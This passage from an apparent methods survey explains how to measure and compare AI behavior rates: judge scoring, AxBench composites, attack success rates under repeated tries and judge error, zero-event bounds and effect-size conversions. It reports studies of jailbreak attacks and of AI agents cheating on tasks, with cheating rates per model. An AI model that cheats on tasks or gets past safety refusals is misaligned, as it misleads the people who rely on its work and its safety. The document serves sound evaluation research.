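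A judge's scores also depend on how researchers present the replies. Lyu and Thompson switched a fine-tuned Qwen judge from scoring replies one at a time to scoring about five together, with worked examples in the prompt. Its agreement with workers on pairs of replies rose from 59.6 to 65.8 percent, but its correlation with workers' average scores for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The new scores mostly reflected a reply's rank within its group, which helps with choosing the best of five but not with measuring how good all five are.

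Corrections need to target the number that researchers plan to report. Lyu and Thompson adjusted the judges' scores to predict the average worker rating, which almost eliminated the average bias. But when they applied the cutoff to the adjusted scores, the acceptance rate was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting the scores to directly predict the chance of acceptance reduced the error in the overall acceptance rate to 0.1 points or less. Predicting the same chance for every reply did about as well, though, so matching the overall rate doesn't show that a judge can tell good replies from bad ones.

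Their paper ends with a reporting standard for studies that average judge scores or turn them into rates. In plain terms, it asks researchers to:

- Decide what they want to measure, such as single replies or whole occupations, before choosing a judge.
- Report how often the judge orders pairs correctly, how often it ties, and whether the order of presentation affects the result.
- Report the average bias, the spread relative to human scores, the full distribution and the rates at several cutoffs.
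- Compare the judge with simple predictors, such as one that only counts words.
- Calculate uncertainty in a way that respects how they sampled the tasks, and report how reliable the human ratings are.
- Confirm the chosen setup on data they did not use to choose it.

The third item is the most useful for interpreting effect sizes because, with the full distributions for the baseline and the intervention, readers can apply another cutoff and check whether the conclusion changes.

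### Composite scores and AxBench

Some studies combine several scores into one. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), gives each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

At least one 2026 paper that uses AxBench calls the overall score a geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three subscores multiplied together. This can differ noticeably from the harmonic mean, as the table shows for subscores of 2, 2 and 0.5 and for an improvement in the weakest subscore.

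| Type of mean | Subscores 2, 2 and 0.5 | Subscores 2, 2 and 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic (AxBench) | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| Geometric | 1.26 | 1.59 | +0.33 |
| Arithmetic | 1.50 | 1.67 | +0.17 |

The harmonic mean makes the improvement look three times as large as the arithmetic mean does. It suits AxBench's purpose, because a method shouldn't get a high score for repeating a concept in unreadable text. But a reader who mistook a harmonic score for a geometric or arithmetic one would misjudge both the level of the score and the size of the effect.

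A single AxBench reply can't have a subscore of 0.5, so this value could only be an average over replies. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three subscores for each reply and then averages the results, so readers can't reconstruct its overall score from the average subscores. Suppose four replies all get 2 for instruction-following and fluency, and their concept scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their harmonic means are also 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the overall score is 0.5. If the concept scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead, the average subscores stay the same, but the overall score is 0.75. Taking the harmonic mean of the average subscores would give 1.0 in both cases.

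Even with the right formula, different subscores can produce the same composite. Subscores of 2 for concept, 1 for instruction-following and 1 for fluency give 1.2, and so do subscores of 1, 1 and 2. The first reply fully expresses the concept in awkward text, and the second expresses it weakly in fluent text. Stronger steering can move a model from the second kind of reply to the first. This doubles the concept score and halves the fluency score but leaves the composite unchanged, so a reader who sees only the composite would think the extra steering had no effect.

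## When can attack success rates and other behavior rates be compared?

Two behavior rates are comparable when they estimate the same quantity and the judge makes errors equally often in both tests. Many published attack success rates do not meet both conditions. A rate can rise even if the model is no less safe, because the attacker got more tries, the test included harmless requests, or the judge wrongly flagged more replies.

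### What a rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for red teaming, in which people or programs try to draw forbidden output from a model. Researchers often conclude from attack success rates that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better. These conclusions are about estimands, the quantities that the measured rates are meant to estimate. Two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one are different estimands, so comparing them would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind.

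Four choices define the estimand:

- The success rule determines which replies count as forbidden. A cutoff on a judge's score is one such rule.
- The distribution of requests determines what the attacker is trying to obtain.
- The conditions include the model's settings and what the attacker knows and may do.
- The aggregation rule determines how the results of several attempts become one verdict per request.

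Because of the last choice, an "attack success rate" is usually the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attacks that worked.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared only if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity).

The measured rate of cheating by AI agents can depend heavily on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of runs but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. Cheated passes were 15.4 percent of all runs and 37.1 percent of passes. A third figure, a "cheat propensity" of 33.0 percent, apparently also counts runs in which the model cheated and still failed.

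Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 percent with two earlier audits of a similar benchmark, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Only the 3.4 percent has the same denominator as the 37.1 percent. The 0.3 percent is better compared with 15.4 or 33.0 percent. That gap is still very large, but part of the difference between 0.3 and 37.1 percent arises because the 37.1 percent counts only successful runs.

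An intervention can raise the share of passing runs that involve cheating without causing any more cheating, by making the model fail runs that it used to solve honestly. Misalignment rates that exclude incoherent answers can likewise rise without any more misaligned answers.

### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1−p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

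P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last column comes from Chouldechova and colleagues' main case. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, both on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. For the established method, they generated one response per request.

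The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try would count as a success 98 percent of the time with 392 tries and 1 percent of the time with one. Comparing the two figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well.

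The published average of 0.31 is not enough to calculate a best-of-392 rate, because that rate also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 20 percent chance of success per try, the single-try rate is 20 percent and the best-of-49 rate is nearly 100 percent. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, both rates are 20 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real models. They sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. More random sampling lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly above zero on others. The average stayed about the same, but a small chance of success on each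 try adds up over 49 tries. The single-response results partly contradict Huang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 tries per request but trying the unmodified requests only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded at a rate of 0.31 and the best method at 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries at a high temperature, the success rate reached 0.83, whereas many of the attack methods had scored below 0.6.

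At face value, repetition accounts for 52 of the 57 percentage points between 0.31 and 0.88. The true share is uncertain because the two studies used different judges and the higher temperature may have contributed. The result still supports the recommendation that a new method tested with K tries should have to beat K tries of the unmodified request.

Current reports still mix success rates per attempt with rates of at least one success in several attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a public set of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports that in one of these tests, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3 percent, so this is presumably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. The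 success rate per attempt could then be as low as 17 percent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the same model a rate of 11.4 percent per attempt in a public contest with different attacks. Comparing 94.3 with 11.4 would greatly overstate how much the tests disagree.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per person. In contest figures from Gray Swan, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, while 26 percent of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

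### Requests that are not harmful

A success rate also overstates danger if the test treats ordinary questions as attacks. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Even when each request was sent only once and unmodified, models answered 31 to 52 percent of them, and up to 94 percent in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 0.80 in this category as evidence that attacks could defeat OpenAI's ban on such activities, but these ten requests can't support that conclusion. The 0.83 and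 0.88 in the comparison of repeated tries come from the same 160 requests, so neither is a good estimate of how often the model gives harmful help.

Harmless requests also make the effects of interventions look smaller. Suppose 30 percent of a test consists of harmless requests that the model always answers, and a safeguard cuts the success rate on the harmful ones from 40 to 10 percent. The overall rate falls from 58 to 37 percent, which is a drop of 21 points instead of 30, or about a third instead of three quarters.

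### How judge errors change a rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. If α is the true success rate, the judge correctly flags a fraction TPR × α of all replies and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α), so on average:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge must therefore have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. It misses more real successes on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second, and readers could not detect this difference if a paper reported only overall accuracy.

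Judges' error rates differ between models. In one attack study, judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, success rates with a rule-based judge were 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, they were 64 and 36 percent, which reversed the order. Error rates can also differ between attacks, because some attacks make a model produce confused text that judges mistake for compliance.

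If the judge's error rates are the same before and after an intervention, the FPR cancels from the difference:

observed change = (TPR − FPR) × true change

If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true fall of 20 percentage points appears as a fall of 12. Ratios can be distorted much more, especially at low rates. For example, if an intervention cuts the true rate from 10 to 1 percent and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the observed rate falls from 13.5 to 5.9 percent. The tenfold reduction then appears to be a little more than twofold.

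False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe replies 39 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge when they analyzed repeated tries. Some of their 0.83 could therefore be judge error, especially because high temperatures can produce garbled text. The 0.88 may also include judge error, because it too came from about 50 tries.

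### Correcting for judge errors

Solving the first equation for α gives the standard correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two models in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 0.5. Researchers estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of replies. They need separate samples for each model and attack, and for the baseline and the intervention, if the error rates may differ.

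The correction works badly when the behavior is rare. Suppose the observed rate is 5 percent, the TPR is 0.90, and the judge wrongly flagged 3 of 100 safe replies. The corrected rate is 2.3 percent. But with only 100 labeled replies, the 95 percent interval for the FPR runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. At the lower end the corrected rate is 4.9 percent, and at the upper end it is negative, which is impossible. The correction also increases random error in the observed rate, because it divides by TPR − FPR.

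The labels depend on a clear definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues caution against relying on published judge accuracies because few studies define success precisely enough for "accuracy" to have a definite meaning. If two labelers disagree about what counts as harmful help, the correction moves the rate toward one labeler's opinion.

Another approach is to design tasks that don't need a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids most judge error, but the resulting rate covers only the planted opportunities, so an agent that cheats in some other way could still score zero.

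### Percentage points, ratios and odds ratios

Even when two rates are valid and comparable, the size of the gap between them depends on the unit used to express it. For example, Gray Swan's cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table compares three pairs of models, using rates from Gray Swan and Faisal. The models in each pair differ in many ways, so these gaps are not effects of an intervention, but such effects would be calculated the same way.

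| Models compared | Cheating rates | Percentage points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 11.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The last pair has the largest gap in percentage points and the first has the smallest, but the order is reversed for ratios and odds ratios. The odds ratio divides one model's odds of cheating, p/(1−p), by the other's. For the first pair it is (0.041/0.959)/(0.008/0.992), or 5.3.

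Percentage points are the right unit for estimating how many more runs will involve cheating. In 1,000 runs like those in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 would cheat in about 33 more runs than GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in about 119 more runs than Grok 4.7.

The ratio is how many times as often one model cheats as the other. It depends on whether researchers count cheating or honesty. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 5.1 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra is honest only 1.03 times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The ratio also has a maximum, because no model can cheat in more than 100 percent of runs. For example, no model can cheat more than 1.96 times as often as Grok 4.7.

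The odds ratio avoids both problems. Counting honest runs instead of cheating ones turns 5.3 into 1/5.3, which represents the same gap, and the odds ratio has no ceiling. Its natural logarithm is the difference in log-odds, so it suits questions about how strongly something shifted a model's behavior from different starting points. However, readers easily mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In the last pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats 23 percent more often than Grok 4.7, but the odds ratio of 1.6 could be misread as 60 percent more often.

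The difference between units matters just as much for interventions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt against cheating cut the average cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The odds ratio is 5.3, the same as between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the prompt produced a fall of 24.5 percentage points, while the two models differ by 3.3. The prompts also increased cheating in four models, which the average does not show.

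Ratios of small rates are very uncertain. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent were exact, Claude Opus 5.5 could cheat from 1.5 to almost 10 times as often. The difference would be between 0.4 and 7.0 percentage points.

An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8 percent. For a company whose work resembles that one scenario, the relevant rate would be 20 percent.

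### When a behavior never occurs

A result of zero events does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1−p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful replies to them, the upper bound on its true rate of harmful replies is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true rate would produce no harmful replies.

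| True rate of harmful replies | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Nearly 0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If a behavior never appears in 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent. To have less than a 5 percent chance of missing the behavior entirely, a test needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1 percent, 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent and 29,956 if it is 0.01 percent.

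Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favors one possible rate over another twice as high. With 520 prompts, it favors 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about 14, but favors 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful reply. This is correct, but both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1 percent rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520.

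Measuring an intervention's effect takes more data than bounding one model's rate. Kaur estimates that a test with 520 prompts would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent only 23 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model.

Zero counts make both log-odds and odds ratios infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every count. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 500 runs at baseline and in none of 500 after an intervention, the odds with this correction fall by a factor of 21. Adding 0.1 instead gives a factor of 103. The factor mostly reflects the added constant, so the raw counts are more informative.

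### Independent runs and the unit of counting

These calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many versions of the same request. If each group has m similar prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of 25 and a within-group correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of the prompts produces the behavior, the upper bound on its rate rises from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this formula as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation statistically to calculate formal intervals.

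Sampling several responses per prompt creates a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 states that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That is an estimated 1.2 percent of prompts, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. If a single harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent (one harmful response to each of the four prompts) to 1.2 percent (five to each). Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they experience.

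In adaptive red teaming, the attacker chooses each message after seeing the previous reply. An expert who sends 100 such messages has completed one trial, not 100, because the messages depend on each other. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed.

Most developers do not publish enough to resolve these questions. In nine published safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with the information needed to adjust for correlation.

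A test that finds no harmful replies also tells us only about requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. But without evidence that they do, finding no harmful replies in a test doesn't put an upper bound on the rate of harmful replies after release.

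### What a failed attack shows

A high attack success rate alone does not make an attack a good test of safety. Suppose one red-teaming procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 0.90/0.10, or 9. A second procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, so its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 0.15/0.10, or 1.5.

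Both procedures have the same success rate against unsafe models, so this rate can't be used to distinguish between them. Researchers can estimate a procedure's success rate against unsafe models by running it on a model known to have the dangerous behavior. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because researchers first need a model they have good reason to consider safe.

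## Can results in different units be put on one scale?

Some results in different units can be put on one scale, but most conversions assume a particular spread of results, and a wrong assumption can easily double or halve the converted effect. Statisticians developed the standard conversions for trials on people. They are harder to use for language models because a shift in logits applies to individual prompts while a behavior rate averages over them, and because researchers can choose between several very different standard deviations.

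### Six candidates for a common scale

In the formulas below, p₁ and p₀ are the behavior rates with and without the intervention, M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of replies. The pooled standard deviation s combines the spread of the two groups:

s = √{ [(n₁−1)·s₁² + (n₀−1)·s₀²] / (n₁+n₀−2) }

| Measure | Formula | Sampling variance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1−p₀)/n₀ | Counts |
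| Log odds ratio | ln[p₁/(1−p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1−p₀)] | 1/[n₁p₁(1−p₁)] + 1/[n₀p₀(1−p₀)] | Counts |
| Cohen's d | (M₁ − M₀)/s | (n₁+n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/[2(n₁+n₀)] | Means, standard deviations and counts |
| Hedges' g | J·d, where J = 1 − 3/[4(n₁+n₀) − 9] | J² times the variance of d | Same as for d |
| Cohen's h | 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₀ | 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ | Counts |
| Probability of superiority (A) | (wins + ties/2)/(n₁n₀), over all pairs of replies | Estimated by resampling the data | Every score |

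"Risk difference" is the medical term for a change in percentage points. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of medical trials, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against combining risk differences without a specific reason. In medicine, ratios of risks or odds tend to vary less from study to study. The same may be true of steering, because a fixed shift in log-odds produces very different changes in percentage points at different baselines.

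Cohen's d and Hedges' g are both standardized mean differences. Cohen's d overestimates the true effect in small samples, and Hedges' g corrects for this (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). The correction lowers d by 2.7 percent with 15 replies per group and by 0.2 percent with 200.

Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, though less than log-odds do. A rise from 0 to 1 percent and a rise from 50 to 60 percent both give an h of 0.20. The log odds ratio is infinite for the first and 0.41 for the second. Because h stays finite, it is convenient when a behavior never occurs at baseline, but it doesn't translate simply into odds or numbers of replies.

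The probability of superiority (A), suggested earlier for ordinal judge scores, is the chance that a random reply from one group outscores a random reply from the other, with each tie counted as half a win. *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013) illustrates it with the scores 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3. Of the nine possible pairs, the first group wins six and ties two, so A is 7/9, or 0.78. The calculation requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and extreme scores have little influence on it.

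The variances in the table assume that the two groups of replies are independent. Steering experiments usually test the same prompts with and without the intervention, so researchers should calculate the variance of a mean change from the changes on individual prompts.

### Where the factor of 1.81 comes from

Studies sometimes measure the same outcome in different ways. One may report the average sycophancy score, for instance, and another the share of replies above a cutoff. Deeks and colleagues give a formula, published by Chinn in 2000, that links the two kinds of result:

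log odds ratio = d × π/√3 ≈ 1.814 × d

d = log odds ratio × √3/π ≈ 0.5513 × log odds ratio

The formula assumes that the scores in each group follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, and that both groups have the same spread. If a logistic distribution has mean μ and scale k, the share of scores above a cutoff c has log-odds of

(μ − c)/k

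An intervention that raises the mean by Δ therefore raises the log-odds by Δ/k, whatever the cutoff. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is k·π/√3, so d is Δ divided by k·π/√3. Multiplying d by π/√3 gives Δ/k, which is the log odds ratio.

If the scores follow a normal distribution instead, the log odds ratio depends on the cutoff. Suppose an intervention raises a judge's average score from 40 to 55 and the standard deviation is 25 in both groups, so d is 0.6. The formula gives a log odds ratio of 1.09 for any cutoff, but the true value is 0.96 for a cutoff of 50, 1.07 for 70 and 1.33 for 90.

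The logistic and normal conversions between odds ratios and d differ most for rare behaviors. In *How big is a big odds ratio?*, Chen, Cohen and Chen link odds ratios to shifts in a normal distribution. They find that when 1 percent of the comparison group has the outcome, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.47. The logistic formula gives 2.48. It would convert an odds ratio of 3.47 into a d of 0.69, which overstates the effect by more than a third if the normal distribution is the right one. Many attack success rates are near 1 percent, where a few replies in the tail determine the result and researchers can rarely tell which distribution fits.

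Software packages also differ in how they convert results. According to RDocumentation, which hosts manuals for the statistical language R, one function offers both the logistic method and the Cox–Snell method. The Cox–Snell method multiplies d by 1.65, so a d of 0.6 becomes 0.99, compared with 1.09 under the logistic method. A paper that converts its results should therefore name the method.

### Three studies on one scale

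Three hypothetical studies test interventions that make a model more sycophantic. The logit study reports that the average logit difference rose by 2. The rate study reports that the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10 to 30 percent. The judge study reports the rise from 40 to 55 described above, with a standard deviation of 25.

| Study | Reported effect | Log odds ratio | d | Main assumption |
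|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +2 in the logit difference | 2.00 | 1.10 | A shift on each prompt is comparable with a shift in an average rate |
| Rate | 10% to 30% | 1.35 | 0.74 | For d, a logistic scale of sycophancy lies behind the yes-or-no verdicts |
| Judge | 40 to 55 (standard deviation 25) | 1.09 | 0.60 | For the log odds ratio, the scores follow logistic distributions with equal spread |

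The logit study may not have had the strongest intervention, even though the table appears to show that it did. Its log odds ratio is conditional on the prompt, while the rate study's compares averages over all prompts. Averaging usually makes the shift smaller, as in the earlier two-prompt example.

The two results could even come from the same intervention. Suppose the baseline logit differences in the logit study are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of −3.4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the intervention adds 2 to each. If the model samples between two answers at a temperature of 1, the average probability of the sycophantic answer rises from about 10 to about 30 percent, as in the rate study. The log odds ratio of these averages is about 1.33, although the logit difference rises by 2 on every prompt.

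The comparison also depends on temperature. At temperature 0, where only the sign of the logit difference matters, the same intervention raises the rate from 4.5 to 24.2 percent, a log odds ratio of 1.92. To put the logit study on the rate study's scale, researchers need each prompt's answer probability at the rate study's temperature. They can then average these probabilities and calculate the log odds ratio from the averages.

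The rate and judge studies are easier to compare because both measure replies to a mixture of prompts. If each had 200 independent replies per condition, the 95 percent interval for the log odds ratio would run from 0.80 to 1.90 in the rate study and from 0.72 to 1.45 in the judge study. These intervals overlap so much that the data would not show which intervention was stronger, even if the conversion were perfect.

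The judge study's conversion is also doubtful because its scores may be skewed. Deeks and colleagues describe a rough check for skew, which subtracts the lowest possible score from the mean and divides the difference by the standard deviation. A result below 2 suggests skew. If the judge's scale starts at 0, the baseline gives 40/25, or 1.6. Researchers who have the individual scores can avoid the problem by choosing a cutoff and counting the replies above it.

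No conversion can make results for different behaviors comparable, such as the rudeness and power-seeking figures from Raval and colleagues.

### Which standard deviation?

Cohen's d depends as much on the standard deviation as on the effect. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, another chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn that standardizing assumes studies' standard deviations differ only because their scales differ. If one study had more varied participants, the same effect would give a smaller d.

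In medical trials, the spread usually comes from differences between people. In a language model experiment, it can come from differences between prompts, models or languages, or from random sampling of replies. Suppose the judge study's standard deviation of 25 combines a standard deviation of 24 between the prompts' expected scores and one of 7 between repeated replies to the same prompt (variances add, and 24² + 7² = 25²). The intervention raises every prompt's expected score by 15 and leaves the spread unchanged.

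| Standard deviation of | Value | d for a rise of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies to different prompts | 25 | 0.60 |
| Changes between one baseline reply and one changed reply to the same prompt | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Repeated replies to one prompt | 7 | 2.1 |
| Average scores of repeated runs on the same 200 prompts | 0.5 | 30 |
| Repeated replies to one prompt at a temperature of 0 | 0 | Infinite |

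All five rows describe the same rise of 15 points. The d is 30 because each run averages 200 replies, which removes most of the random variation. Doubling the number of prompts would raise it to about 43. At a temperature of 0, repeated replies are identical or nearly so, so even a rise of 1 point can give an arbitrarily large d.

The same thing can happen with identical prompts. In the imagined sycophancy experiment at the start, the model gave the same answer probabilities for all 200 questions, so the logit difference had a standard deviation of 0. The fall of 1.0 in the logit difference would give an infinite d, although the probability of the sycophantic answer fell by only 24 percentage points.

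A standard deviation across models or languages measures how much their averages differ. If researchers compute d by dividing by this standard deviation, adding an unusual model may shrink d even though the other models respond as before. This d can show how consistent an effect is across models, but not how large it is for replies from any one model.

Lakens distinguishes between d_s, which uses the spread of scores within two separate groups, and d_z, which uses the spread of changes in matched pairs. They are linked by the correlation r between the paired scores:

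d_z = d_s / √[2(1−r)]

This holds when both groups have the same spread. In the example, r is 0.92, which turns a d_s of 0.60 into a d_z of 1.5. Papers often call both "Cohen's d". Deeks and colleagues advise against combining standardized differences based on final scores with those based on changes, though they note that the choice made no difference to the combined results in a study of 21 osteoarthritis meta-analyses. That finding may not carry over to language models, whose scores on the same prompt can be very highly correlated.

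An intervention can also change the spread. If steering cut the standard deviation of the replies from 25 to 5, the pooled standard deviation would be 18 and d would rise from 0.60 to 0.83 with no change in the means. Glass's delta avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone. Higgins and colleagues also allow a standard deviation from a large outside sample.

For most alignment experiments, a sensible default is to calculate d by dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation of single baseline replies across prompts, at a stated temperature. This standard deviation resembles the spread between people in a medical trial and doesn't shrink when researchers add more samples. It depends on how varied the prompts are, so values of d are comparable only between studies that use similar prompt sets or the same standard deviation from an outside source.

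### A d of 2.66 from sixteen languages

The way researchers form their groups can produce a very large d, as the multilingual study *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) shows. Fukui simulated conversations among ten agents, all played by a language model, in a scenario of mounting coercion. The intervention was a prompt telling agents to refuse harmful acts and protect others. The outcome, the Collective Pathology Index, adds standardized measures of private monologue and sexual content and subtracts a standardized measure of protective speech.

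In the first stage, Fukui ran the scenario in 16 languages, giving the prompt to either none or all of the agents, and planned 15 runs for each combination. The index rose in eight languages, including Dutch (+1.87) and Japanese (+0.77), and fell in eight, including English (−2.49) and Russian (−1.83). Fukui grouped the languages by whether the index rose or fell, then compared the size of the change between the two groups. The groups separated completely, with a Cohen's d of 2.663 and a p-value below 0.001.

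Complete separation was guaranteed, because every positive number is larger than every negative one. Splitting by sign also tends to produce a large d. If random numbers from a standard normal distribution are split this way, the two halves have means of about +0.80 and −0.80 and standard deviations of about 0.60. Their d is 2.65, almost the same as the published 2.66. The published figure is therefore no evidence that there are two kinds of language, and it doesn't measure how strongly the prompt affected behavior.

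Several languages could have ended up in either group by chance. If the runs varied about as much as in Fukui's earlier study of English and Japanese, each language's change has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Six of the 16 changes were smaller than 0.5 in either direction.

Fukui also recalculated the index with 27 combinations of weights, and the groups differed every time. This check tests whether the result depends on the weights, but not whether it comes from how the languages were sorted into groups, because the reweighted indices contain the same three components as the index used to sort them. A better test would sort the languages using half of the runs and measure the difference between the groups in the other half.

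The second stage could have provided such a test, because Fukui registered the groups before running new simulations in which three, five or seven agents received the prompt. The prompt's effect differed between the groups (interaction coefficient 0.684, p = 0.0003). This result is independent of the sorting only if the analysis excluded the first-stage runs. The paper's main regression for another outcome included them, using all 1,174 runs from both stages.

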